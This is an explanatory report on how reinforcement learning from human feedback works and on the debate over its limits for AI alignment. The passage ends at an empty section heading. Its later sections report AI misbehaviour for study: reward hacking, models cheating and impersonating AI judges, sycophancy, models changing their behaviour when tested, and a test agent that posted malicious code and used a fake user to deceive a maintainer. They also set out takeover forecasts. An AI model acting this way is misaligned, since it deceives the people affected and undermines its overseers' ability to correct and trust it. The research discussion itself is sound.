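# Limits of human feedback as a basis for AI alignment

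## How human ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgments of its outputs. Raters, who may be paid workers, experts or ordinary users, mark which outputs they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The method helped turn language models from predictors of text into assistants that follow instructions. Researchers disagree about how far it can serve as a basis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

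The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with people's intentions, values or norms. The definition doesn't specify whether those people are developers, users or society as a whole. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the narrower aim of making a language model follow its user's instructions and meet unstated expectations, such as that its answers be true and harmless. A model that has completed only its first stage of training does neither reliably, because that stage only teaches it to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Given a question, it may respond with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

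### Why developers turned to ratings

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Somebody would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often reward behaviour nobody wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but this fails when they cannot perform it themselves, as with a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

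People can judge a behaviour by watching it, even when it is hard to write a reward for it by hand. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. With about an hour of this feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, though they saw no clear way to write a reward for one by hand. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some tasks and the system learned just as much from them.

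The other obstacle was the human time required, because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. So the team trained a reward model, which predicts how raters would judge an output, and used its predictions in place of most human ratings. Raters then had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time.

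The same reasoning applies to text. Hardly anyone could write a formula for a tactful reply to a grieving friend, but most people can say which of two replies is more tactful.

### The procedure, step by step

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, is a convenient example because Ouyang and colleagues published how they trained it. They began with GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first dataset, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. This gave them a starting model that made a fair attempt at following instructions.

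The team then collected several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, since four ranked outputs yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

The team then fitted the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. The raters never supplied such a number, only an order of preference, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. That rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from pairwise choices:

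P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of answers A and B. If the rewards are equal, a rater is as likely to choose one answer as the other (50%). If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap between rewards affects the predictions, so adding 100 to every reward would change none of them. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

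Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the gaps between its rewards match the choices people made. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model gives A a reward 2 higher than B's. The loss is about 0.13 if the rater chose A and about 2.13 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two rewards closer together and may reverse their order.

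The formula assumes that raters disagree by chance, often when two answers are close and rarely when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought that people also make mistakes on easy cases, so they allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. With that change, a gap of 2 gives 84% instead of 88%, and even the largest gap gives no more than 95%. Both versions account for random error, which differs from rater to rater and averages out, but not for systematic error, which raters share. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher reward.

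Developers can measure how much raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that any two of their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. As a rough illustration, if every pair of answers had the same reward gap and raters chose independently, that level of agreement would mean that each rater picked the favoured answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. The reward models predicted contractors' choices about as well as one contractor predicts another's. In a separate test, they matched the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no agreement statistics.

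The last step trains the starting model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The starting model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The prompts have no human labels, so raters influence this step only through the reward model. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest model it scored had 175 billion.

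Left to itself, this step would go too far. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, most of them in this case from models close to the starting one, and its scores for very different answers are closer to guesses. A model that searches hard for high scores may find places where those guesses are wrong. Earning a high score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose is known as reward hacking, and developers try to hold it back with a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The quantity the model maximises is then

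reward(x, y) − β × log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave to it. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 2.3 × β, and the reward has to be high enough to justify that. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, so that it learns little from the ratings. A small β lets it learn more and also gives it more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary text prediction at this stage, because RLHF had made the model worse at certain standard language tests.

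Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback during training, rather than all at the start, kept their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

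The safety case for training on human ratings is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes harmless outputs more likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies two strong assumptions in this argument: that raters recognise good performance, and that the reward model represents the raters faithfully.

### Whose judgment, and of what kind

Paid comparisons are the classic form of human feedback. OpenAI hired its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that partly measured how well they spotted harmful outputs. It gave them detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. The contractors usually hadn't written the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors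 and researchers, rather than human values in general.

Developers use expert graders for outputs that a layperson cannot judge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with kidney disease and a history of falls. Assessing the answer takes medical knowledge, and even an experienced doctor would need time to do it. Experts also test finished models before release. Their findings help developers decide whether to launch, but count as human feedback, as this report uses the term, only if developers also train on them.

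Users also supply ratings, usually by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings are plentiful and come from the person who asked the question, but nobody has screened or instructed that person. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added such ratings as a reward signal. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, partly because the users who tried it liked it, and soon withdrew it.

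Written rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models describe in general terms how a model should behave, whereas a rating judges one particular output. In practice, developers use the two together. Raters follow instructions, which can determine their ratings. For example, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when rating for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Developers can also have a model judge outputs by applying the written principles, which is called AI feedback.

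### What critics object to

Several objections follow fairly directly from the procedure. People can rate only a small fraction of what a model will produce, so the reward model has to estimate ratings for the rest. Raters make mistakes, and training passes on the ones they share. They also judge an answer before anyone knows its consequences; Ouyang and colleagues dropped a question about whether outputs were "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how people would use them. The process exposes people to harm, since somebody has to read violent or abusive output to mark it down, and users who rate a released model are already dealing with its faults. Finally, raters need outputs they can understand and check, which may become rarer as models are used for work beyond their raters' competence.

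### How much current systems depend on ratings

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that methods for making general-purpose models helpful and harmless "mainly rely on human feedback". They called RLHF the "principal paradigm" for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its first stage, but they also called approval a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour. In an update to the previous edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had described human feedback as sometimes inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. They also noted new work on detecting misleading patterns in the feedback and on giving raters better tools for finding errors.

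The later stages of training now combine human ratings with other signals. The 2026 report lists RLHF beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the score, and notes that synthetic data is reducing the human labour involved. OpenAI's 2025 account describes a similar mixture, with rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the model behaves.

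Developers rarely publish those weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies usually limit what they share about training data, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or intellectual property. They add that the public does not know how much the most advanced models' training relies on AI assistance for raters. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic confirms that it still engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that later training aims at the values in Claude's constitution. The passages on training data and crowd workers do not give the number of ratings or explain how Anthropic combines them with the constitution. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 mentions data that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". In the summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content that EU rules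 require, OpenAI puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and lists "human-generated text" as one category among several. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents how much of a current model's behaviour comes from human ratings and how much from written principles or automatic checks.

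## The case for human feedback as the basis of alignment

Defenders of human feedback make four main arguments: people can judge work that they could not do themselves; a reward model trained on a limited number of judgments can score many more outputs; better methods can fix the known faults; and only people can say what people want. Most defenders conclude only that human feedback is useful and can be improved, and few claim that it is enough to align AI systems.

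### People can judge what they cannot do

A diner who cannot cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. Christiano and colleagues designed their 2017 system for tasks like this, which are easier to judge than to demonstrate. This matters for alignment because a model that learns from people's judgments can keep improving for as long as they can tell better from worse, while one that imitates people will struggle to become much better than they are.

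The team first used tasks that already had a score, so that they could compare training on human feedback with training on the score itself. During training on human feedback, the system had no access to the score, and the contractors who judged its behaviour had only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the system close to the level it reached when it trained on the true score.

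Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons per game the system learned a good deal in most of them. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it did worse than a system trained on the true score, even when an error-free program made the comparisons instead of the contractors. In the driving game Enduro, the system learned better from human feedback than from the game's own score. An untrained system almost never overtakes another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

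The researchers then taught the system behaviours that had no score by judging the clips themselves. The backflip took 900 comparisons, and moving another simulated robot forward on one leg took 800. Keeping a car level with the traffic in Enduro took about 1,300. People judged so little of the system's experience that their labour was cheap. For an Atari game, about five hours at the US minimum wage cost $36, compared with $25 for a day's computing.

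In most of these tasks, raters can see what they need to know in a second or two of video. But with human feedback, the system never got past the first level of the game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that its short clips were confusing to judge. The experiments are good evidence that judging is easier than doing when the result is easy to see. They are much weaker evidence about long computer programs or legal arguments, where finding a fault may take as much skill as writing the program or argument.

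### A few labels go a long way

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language, using rankings from about 40 contractors that yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt carefully chosen to get it to follow instructions.

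Some of this gain came from example answers that contractors had written. The ratings also added a good deal, since InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on those examples. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, and the team concluded that RLHF did more for helpfulness than making a model 100 times larger.

The team also trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, whereas about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which a person has to judge.

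The effect extended beyond the people and prompts in the training data. Contractors who had not supplied any of the ratings preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages (though it sometimes replied in English anyway) and answer questions about code. The evidence on languages and code consists of selected examples, not measurements. It still matters because having people supervise every task a model might do would be too expensive.

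Preference ratings will make a model trained to score well on them look better than it is, so other measures deserve more weight. On tasks where answers should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. It did no better on tests of bias. Training put helpfulness first, and the model mostly did what users asked, even when that could cause harm.

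### Better methods for known faults

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of pointing out that it isn't. It also hedged on questions with fairly plain answers, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They attributed the socks answer to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They believed both faults would shrink dramatically if people looked for such failures and added them to the data.

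Defenders of human feedback generalise from cases like these, arguing that a fault in the model often comes from a fault in how the feedback was collected, and that the remedy is to collect it better. Sometimes that just means paying for more of it. To save money, most InstructGPT comparisons were each rated by only one contractor. Several ratings of each would have shown where people disagree and averaged out random errors.

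The design of the rating task and the timing of the feedback also matter. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and that the system learned more from a comparison of longer clips. Still frames would have required many more comparisons. When the team gathered all the feedback at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

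Raters can also get better at the job. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which paid participants fact-checked sentences written by Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had gained practice. Part of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out in between. AI assistance helped less experienced raters when it showed them evidence without a verdict, but it gave practised raters no significant benefit.

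Some questions are too broad for any one expert to check the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama) proposes asking each expert for a narrower judgment. A heart specialist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem is not cardiovascular. This judgment is a complementary label, which marks one answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Enough of these labels from different specialists could provide a usable signal.

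These examples are good evidence that many faults have practical remedies, but people can fix only the faults they notice. The socks answer was easy to diagnose because it was absurd. If every rater missed a plausible error, nobody would know to rewrite the instructions.

### Only people can say what people want

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues take the goal to be AI that behaves in ways people prefer. If that is the goal, it is hard to see how anyone could confirm success without asking people at some point. This is the argument defenders of human feedback expect to hold even if AI becomes better than people at nearly every kind of checking.

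Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) made the case for human feedback in a blog post about human–AI complementarity, the idea that people and AI systems make different mistakes and so can judge better together than either can alone. Jain and colleagues developed the position in their 2025 paper with three reasons to keep people involved. People may retain some abilities that AI lacks. An AI rater might also learn to scheme and sabotage the ratings, whereas societies have long experience of deciding how far to trust people. And human values change, so an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them.

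The claim about abilities is the easiest to test. In the fact-checking study, an AI rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the majority verdict of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters could also see evidence that the AI had found. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences.

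Rishub Jain, the lead author, later led two broader studies, which were less successful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on factual questions, reasoning, long documents and deception detection. Combining human and AI answers gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which items those were.

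*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement from combining human and AI judgments on safety-related tasks. Groups of three raters were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on about 500 of the 3,957 items (12.7%), so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other, which suggests that a human opinion adds something a second AI would not. But across 260 setups for combining the judgments, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using whichever source was better. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that are hard for models, so people would probably have less to add on ordinary ones.

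These results give some support to defenders of human feedback, since people know things that the models miss. But developers don't yet have a reliable way to tell when to trust people's judgment.

The argument about values would hold even if people were no better than AI at checking facts. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as cases where people are more accurate than AI by definition. They accept that the form of human input may change. If AI raters provide the training signal, people may still train and evaluate those raters, and if developers train on written principles instead, somebody still has to write them.

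A reader of the original post objected that this works only for easy questions, because people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. The reader also expected AI to become good enough at prediction to make consultation unnecessary. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal, for example, is a physical system, so a capable AI could predict its verdict and treat the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, holding the meeting adds nothing except the risk that the AI could manipulate the people in the room.

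Bridgers, replying on behalf of her co-authors, granted that "accuracy" was a misleading word and that people are often bad at stating or applying their values. But she argued that people are the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to elicit. If nobody would endorse an AI's action under the best conditions for judging it, the action does not fit human values. She suggested getting better information through deliberation among carefully selected people, with AI helping to find inconsistencies in what they say. For example, they might answer a series of questions, then criticise a constitution that an AI drafts from their answers.

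She asked how anyone would know that the simulated committee's predictions were accurate. People would have to provide some input to test them, and keep doing so because values change and systems drift. Even an AI that predicted people perfectly might deceive them or behave differently once in use. She agreed that people could be less involved if the tests went well.

Bridgers seems right about testing. A prediction of what a committee would decide is hard to trust until such predictions have been compared with real decisions, and a good record on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. But her reply also leaves a smaller role for ratings. She accepted that human input doesn't have to be the feedback on individual responses that current RLHF uses, and a few well-designed tests of an AI's predictions would require far fewer judgments than training does. The reader agreed that information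 about human values has to come from people. They still disagree about how often to ask people, and whether to aim for better human answers or for a model of human values that can handle inconsistent ones.

### How much defenders claim

The people who developed RLHF for language models have mostly made modest claims for it. Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" and described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of *The RLHF Book*, concludes that RLHF will never be fully solved, because preferences shift with time and presentation and no way of combining different people's preferences can satisfy every standard of fairness. It still describes RLHF as a useful approximation, particularly for style and performance on concrete tasks.

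More recent optimism is usually about current methods as a whole and tends to come with reservations. Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 and the 2022 papers and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, published an essay in January 2026 titled *Alignment is not solved* and subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

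Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, comes closest to the strong claim. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* he argues that intent alignment, where an AI tries to do what people want, "is basically happening", though he says he is not fully convinced. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

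He thinks that models already pick up an understanding of human values from the text they learn to predict, and that progress is smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it. These reasons have little to do with ratings, and someone could accept them and still give human feedback only a supporting role. In the same Transformer article, Leike agreed that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but said they were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman. His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger thought the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody had yet had to do.

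## The case against human feedback as the basis of alignment

Few critics deny that human feedback has made language models more useful. They object to relying on it for alignment. Different critics have given different reasons, and the full argument combines points from several sources:

1. Explicit guidance is finite.
2. Raters make mistakes, and they share some of them.
3. Raters judge an output before its consequences appear. Critics call such feedback short-sighted, or myopic.
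4. Collecting ratings puts people in contact with models that may be harmful.
5. People can judge only outputs they can interpret. Ratings are therefore worth less as legibility falls, legibility being how far a person can understand and check an output.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) comes closest to making these points together. The survey covers limited budgets, mistaken raters and tasks too hard for people to judge. It treats the emotional strain of rating mainly as a cause of mistakes. It addresses later consequences only indirectly, by noting that reward models learn what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them.

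### What follows from each premise

Someone who accepts all five premises could conclude that developers should supplement human feedback with other safeguards, or that they should replace it. Most of the premises support only the first conclusion.

Every training signal, including human feedback, provides limited guidance. A test suite has a finite number of tests and a constitution has a finite number of sentences, so a model that learns from either must extrapolate, just as a reward model does from ratings. AI raters can produce far more judgments than people can, which is a good reason to use them alongside human raters, but something still has to determine how they judge.

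Adding more raters reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of nine 95%. But if all raters are wrong about the same quarter of the answers, a thousand of them do no better than one. Correcting shared errors requires a check from some other source, and such errors justify dropping the raters only if that source makes fewer or less harmful errors.

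The objection that raters judge answers before seeing their consequences is mostly about the timing of feedback. Developers could ask raters again a month later, or show them a simulation of an answer's consequences before they rate it. Both are forms of hindsight feedback and still depend on human ratings. Automatic checks can have the same problem, since a test suite gives its result before anyone has used the software.

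Rating can expose people to disturbing material, which would be an objection to human feedback even if every rating were correct. This is a reason for developers to pass the most disturbing material to AI raters, but they can still ask people about harmless things, such as which of two holiday itineraries they prefer. A similar objection applies to models that can act in the world, because it would be reckless to let a dangerous action happen so that someone can mark it down. Raters can judge the plan before the model carries it out, but they then have to judge it without seeing the consequences, so attempts to reduce the harm from collecting feedback can make the feedback more short-sighted.

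The premise about legibility gives the most support to replacing human feedback. If nobody can tell a good output from a bad one, asking more people or asking them later may not help. But this supports replacing human feedback only for outputs that people cannot check. Being unable to follow a 10,000-page proof does not make people worse at rating a letter to a landlord.

### The premise that replacement needs

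Even for outputs that people cannot check, the case for replacing human feedback requires a sixth premise, that some other method works better. A doctor with an unreliable test for a disease gains nothing by abandoning the test if the only alternative is worse.

AI raters matter most for outputs that people cannot check, but it is hard to show that they outperform people there, because researchers would need to know the right verdicts on those outputs. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that people can read a weaker model's transcript and see whether anything is wrong, but have no way to obtain the ground truth for systems smarter than they are.

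The alternatives to human feedback have problems too, which gives some reason for caution. Developers turned to human feedback partly because hand-written rewards went wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a game that put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained against AI judges can learn to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, and can even impersonate the judge. A monitor that catches cheating early in training may therefore miss it later.

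Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, accept that feedback has improved language models but call both human and AI feedback "woefully insufficient" for safety. One of their objections is that a rater asked to choose the less harmful of two answers must prefer one even when both are harmful, and training then makes the model more likely to give that answer. The same problem arises when the rater is an AI.

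Their proposal draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from a whole system, including its users and the institutions around it. They argue that no design choice about the model alone can make it safe. That seems right, but it doesn't give developers a new way to decide which outputs to reinforce. On this point, even a severe criticism of human feedback is closer to a case for supplementing it than for replacing it.

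### Tractable problems and fundamental limits

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the model that developers train with it. They call a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They class ten of the problems as fundamental, including four that concern the human feedback itself.

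Two of the four arguments against relying on human feedback concern human judgment. First, people cannot evaluate difficult work well, even with full information and plenty of time. Second, models can mislead people, so training may reward outputs that only seem good.

High-quality, varied feedback takes more effort to collect, so developers with a limited budget have to choose, for example, between gathering ratings efficiently and including long conversations. Judgments that convey more information also take more effort to give.

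Casper and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a rater who always values type A actions at 1. The rater values type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merits in the other 60% and values them at 0. In direct comparisons A wins 60% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward model would score A about 0.4 higher than B, even though the rater's valuations average 4 for B and 1 for A. Comparisons record which action won but not by how much. Numerical scores would keep that information, but people differ more in how they use them.

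The survey describes the line between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and calls five of the 23 labels marginal. Some of the labels do look hard to defend. The survey labels people's tendency to be fooled fundamental because human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome", but it labels simple mistakes tractable. By that reasoning, simple mistakes should be fundamental too, because people will never stop making them.

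Training can exploit errors that raters share much more than it can exploit their individual slips. Suppose a rating is the sum of an answer's real value and the rater's error, and that across answers both follow bell curves of the same width, independently of each other. An answer rated 2 points above average will then, on average, be only 1 point better, and the other point will be error. If the errors spread twice as widely as the real values, the expected improvement falls to 0.4 points. Averaging several ratings shrinks only the errors that raters don't share, and a model that learns what people tend to overrate can make the shared errors larger. Careless slips therefore seem more manageable than a shared weakness for confident prose.

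The label "fundamental" also covers problems that would remain under any method. Every way of gathering guidance, including writing software tests, involves a trade-off between cost and quality. Casper and colleagues call it a fundamental problem that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, but explain in an appendix that this is a limitation of alignment in general. Such problems give developers reason to expect imperfection, but no reason to prefer another method.

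Some tractable problems also become fundamental as tasks get harder. The survey classes raters' incomplete view of what a model did as tractable because developers can show them everything the model saw, though it acknowledges that presenting this comprehensibly may be difficult. This is easy for a short conversation, but if an agent has read 50,000 files, raters would get more information than anyone can absorb. They would then face the fundamental problem of evaluating difficult tasks.

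Finally, the strength of this case depends heavily on what counts as RLHF. Difficult tasks are given their label because a solution would mean "no longer using human feedback in the way that RLHF does". Human feedback could still be used in another way, perhaps with AI assistance or on smaller pieces of work. Casper and colleagues propose defence in depth, which combines several safeguards that fail in different circumstances so that one catches what another misses. They don't recommend abandoning human feedback. They add that defence in depth may be hard to achieve, because many of RLHF's problems also affect the alternatives.

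The taxonomy supports the critics' case less than its title might suggest. Of the four fundamental limits on human feedback, the two about cost mostly require better budgeting. The two about judgment are more serious because both are likely to get worse as models become more capable.

### The regress argument

A common response to those two limits is to train AI assistants that help people judge, for example by pointing out errors or finding evidence. The regress argument is that this relies on the same judgment it is supposed to repair, because somebody has to decide when an assistant has helped. If raters decide, the assistant is rewarded for seeming helpful, and a rater who cannot tell a sound program from a flawed one may not be able to tell a sound criticism from a merely persuasive one. Developers could use some other measure of helpfulness, but the assistant might learn to exploit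 flaws in that measure. If a second assistant checks the first, somebody still has to decide whether the second one has helped.

It also isn't enough for honest help to beat deception most of the time, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. If misleading arguments reliably win on even a few subjects, a model under strong enough training pressure may find them.

The best reply is that assistance changes what people have to judge. Someone who would never find a division by zero on line 4,000 of a program can often confirm it once an assistant points to the line. This extends the defenders' argument that judging is easier than doing to the work of judging itself. A method called debate tries to use this idea systematically by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge and narrow their disagreement to a step small enough for the judge to check.

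Developers can also reward an assistant on cases where they already know the answer. They might plant a bug in a program and reward the assistant for finding it, whether or not the rater felt helped. The reward then depends on a fact the developers arranged in advance, not on a judgment that would itself need checking.

This reply refutes the claim that assistance must fail because people are fallible, but it doesn't show that assistance will work on tasks far beyond human ability. People can only plant bugs they know how to create, and an assistant that finds those may not find, or may not report, kinds that nobody has thought of. Some disagreements also can't be settled by checking a single step. Whether a country should adopt a new pension system, for example, may depend on hundreds of uncertain judgments, none of them decisive.

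Researchers still disagree sharply about how far such methods can go. In *Transcript*, the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the text of an August 2026 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream alignment plans, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution. Yudkowsky said he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superhuman systems. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed, and the two argued at length about scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to judge.

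Replacing human raters with an AI rater also faces the regress problem, because people would still have to judge whether the AI rater can be trusted. They would make fewer judgments, but harder ones.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, has become more alarmed than most about where AI training is heading. He opened his Hinton Lectures, given over three nights in Toronto in November 2026, by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

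In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) paraphrases both Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that training gives AI an incentive to get a high score but doesn't teach it to genuinely help people, so RLHF is a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Field directly quotes only Hinton on this point. He said that getting a system to produce "answers that humans like" does not ensure that it pursues the goals people intended.

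Christiano's example was a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When people got in its way, it used a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that its request was reasonable. This fits the complaint about scores, because the agent pursued its task at other people's expense. But it is weak evidence about human ratings in particular, because a model trained only on automatic checks might also learn to treat people as obstacles.

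Christiano attributes only part of the danger to training. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also pointed to models that notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, competition between developers, and the lack of any reliable way to slow down. His forecast depends on all of these and on how quickly AI improves. Someone could therefore share his view of RLHF but think the risk is much lower, or share his forecast but blame competition between companies.

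Paul Christiano's view of the remedies is also more moderate than a call to abandon human feedback. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him a few days after the lectures and reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. The hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving AI itself. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution, possibly without being able to check it.

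## Whether rater mistakes and limited labour can be overcome

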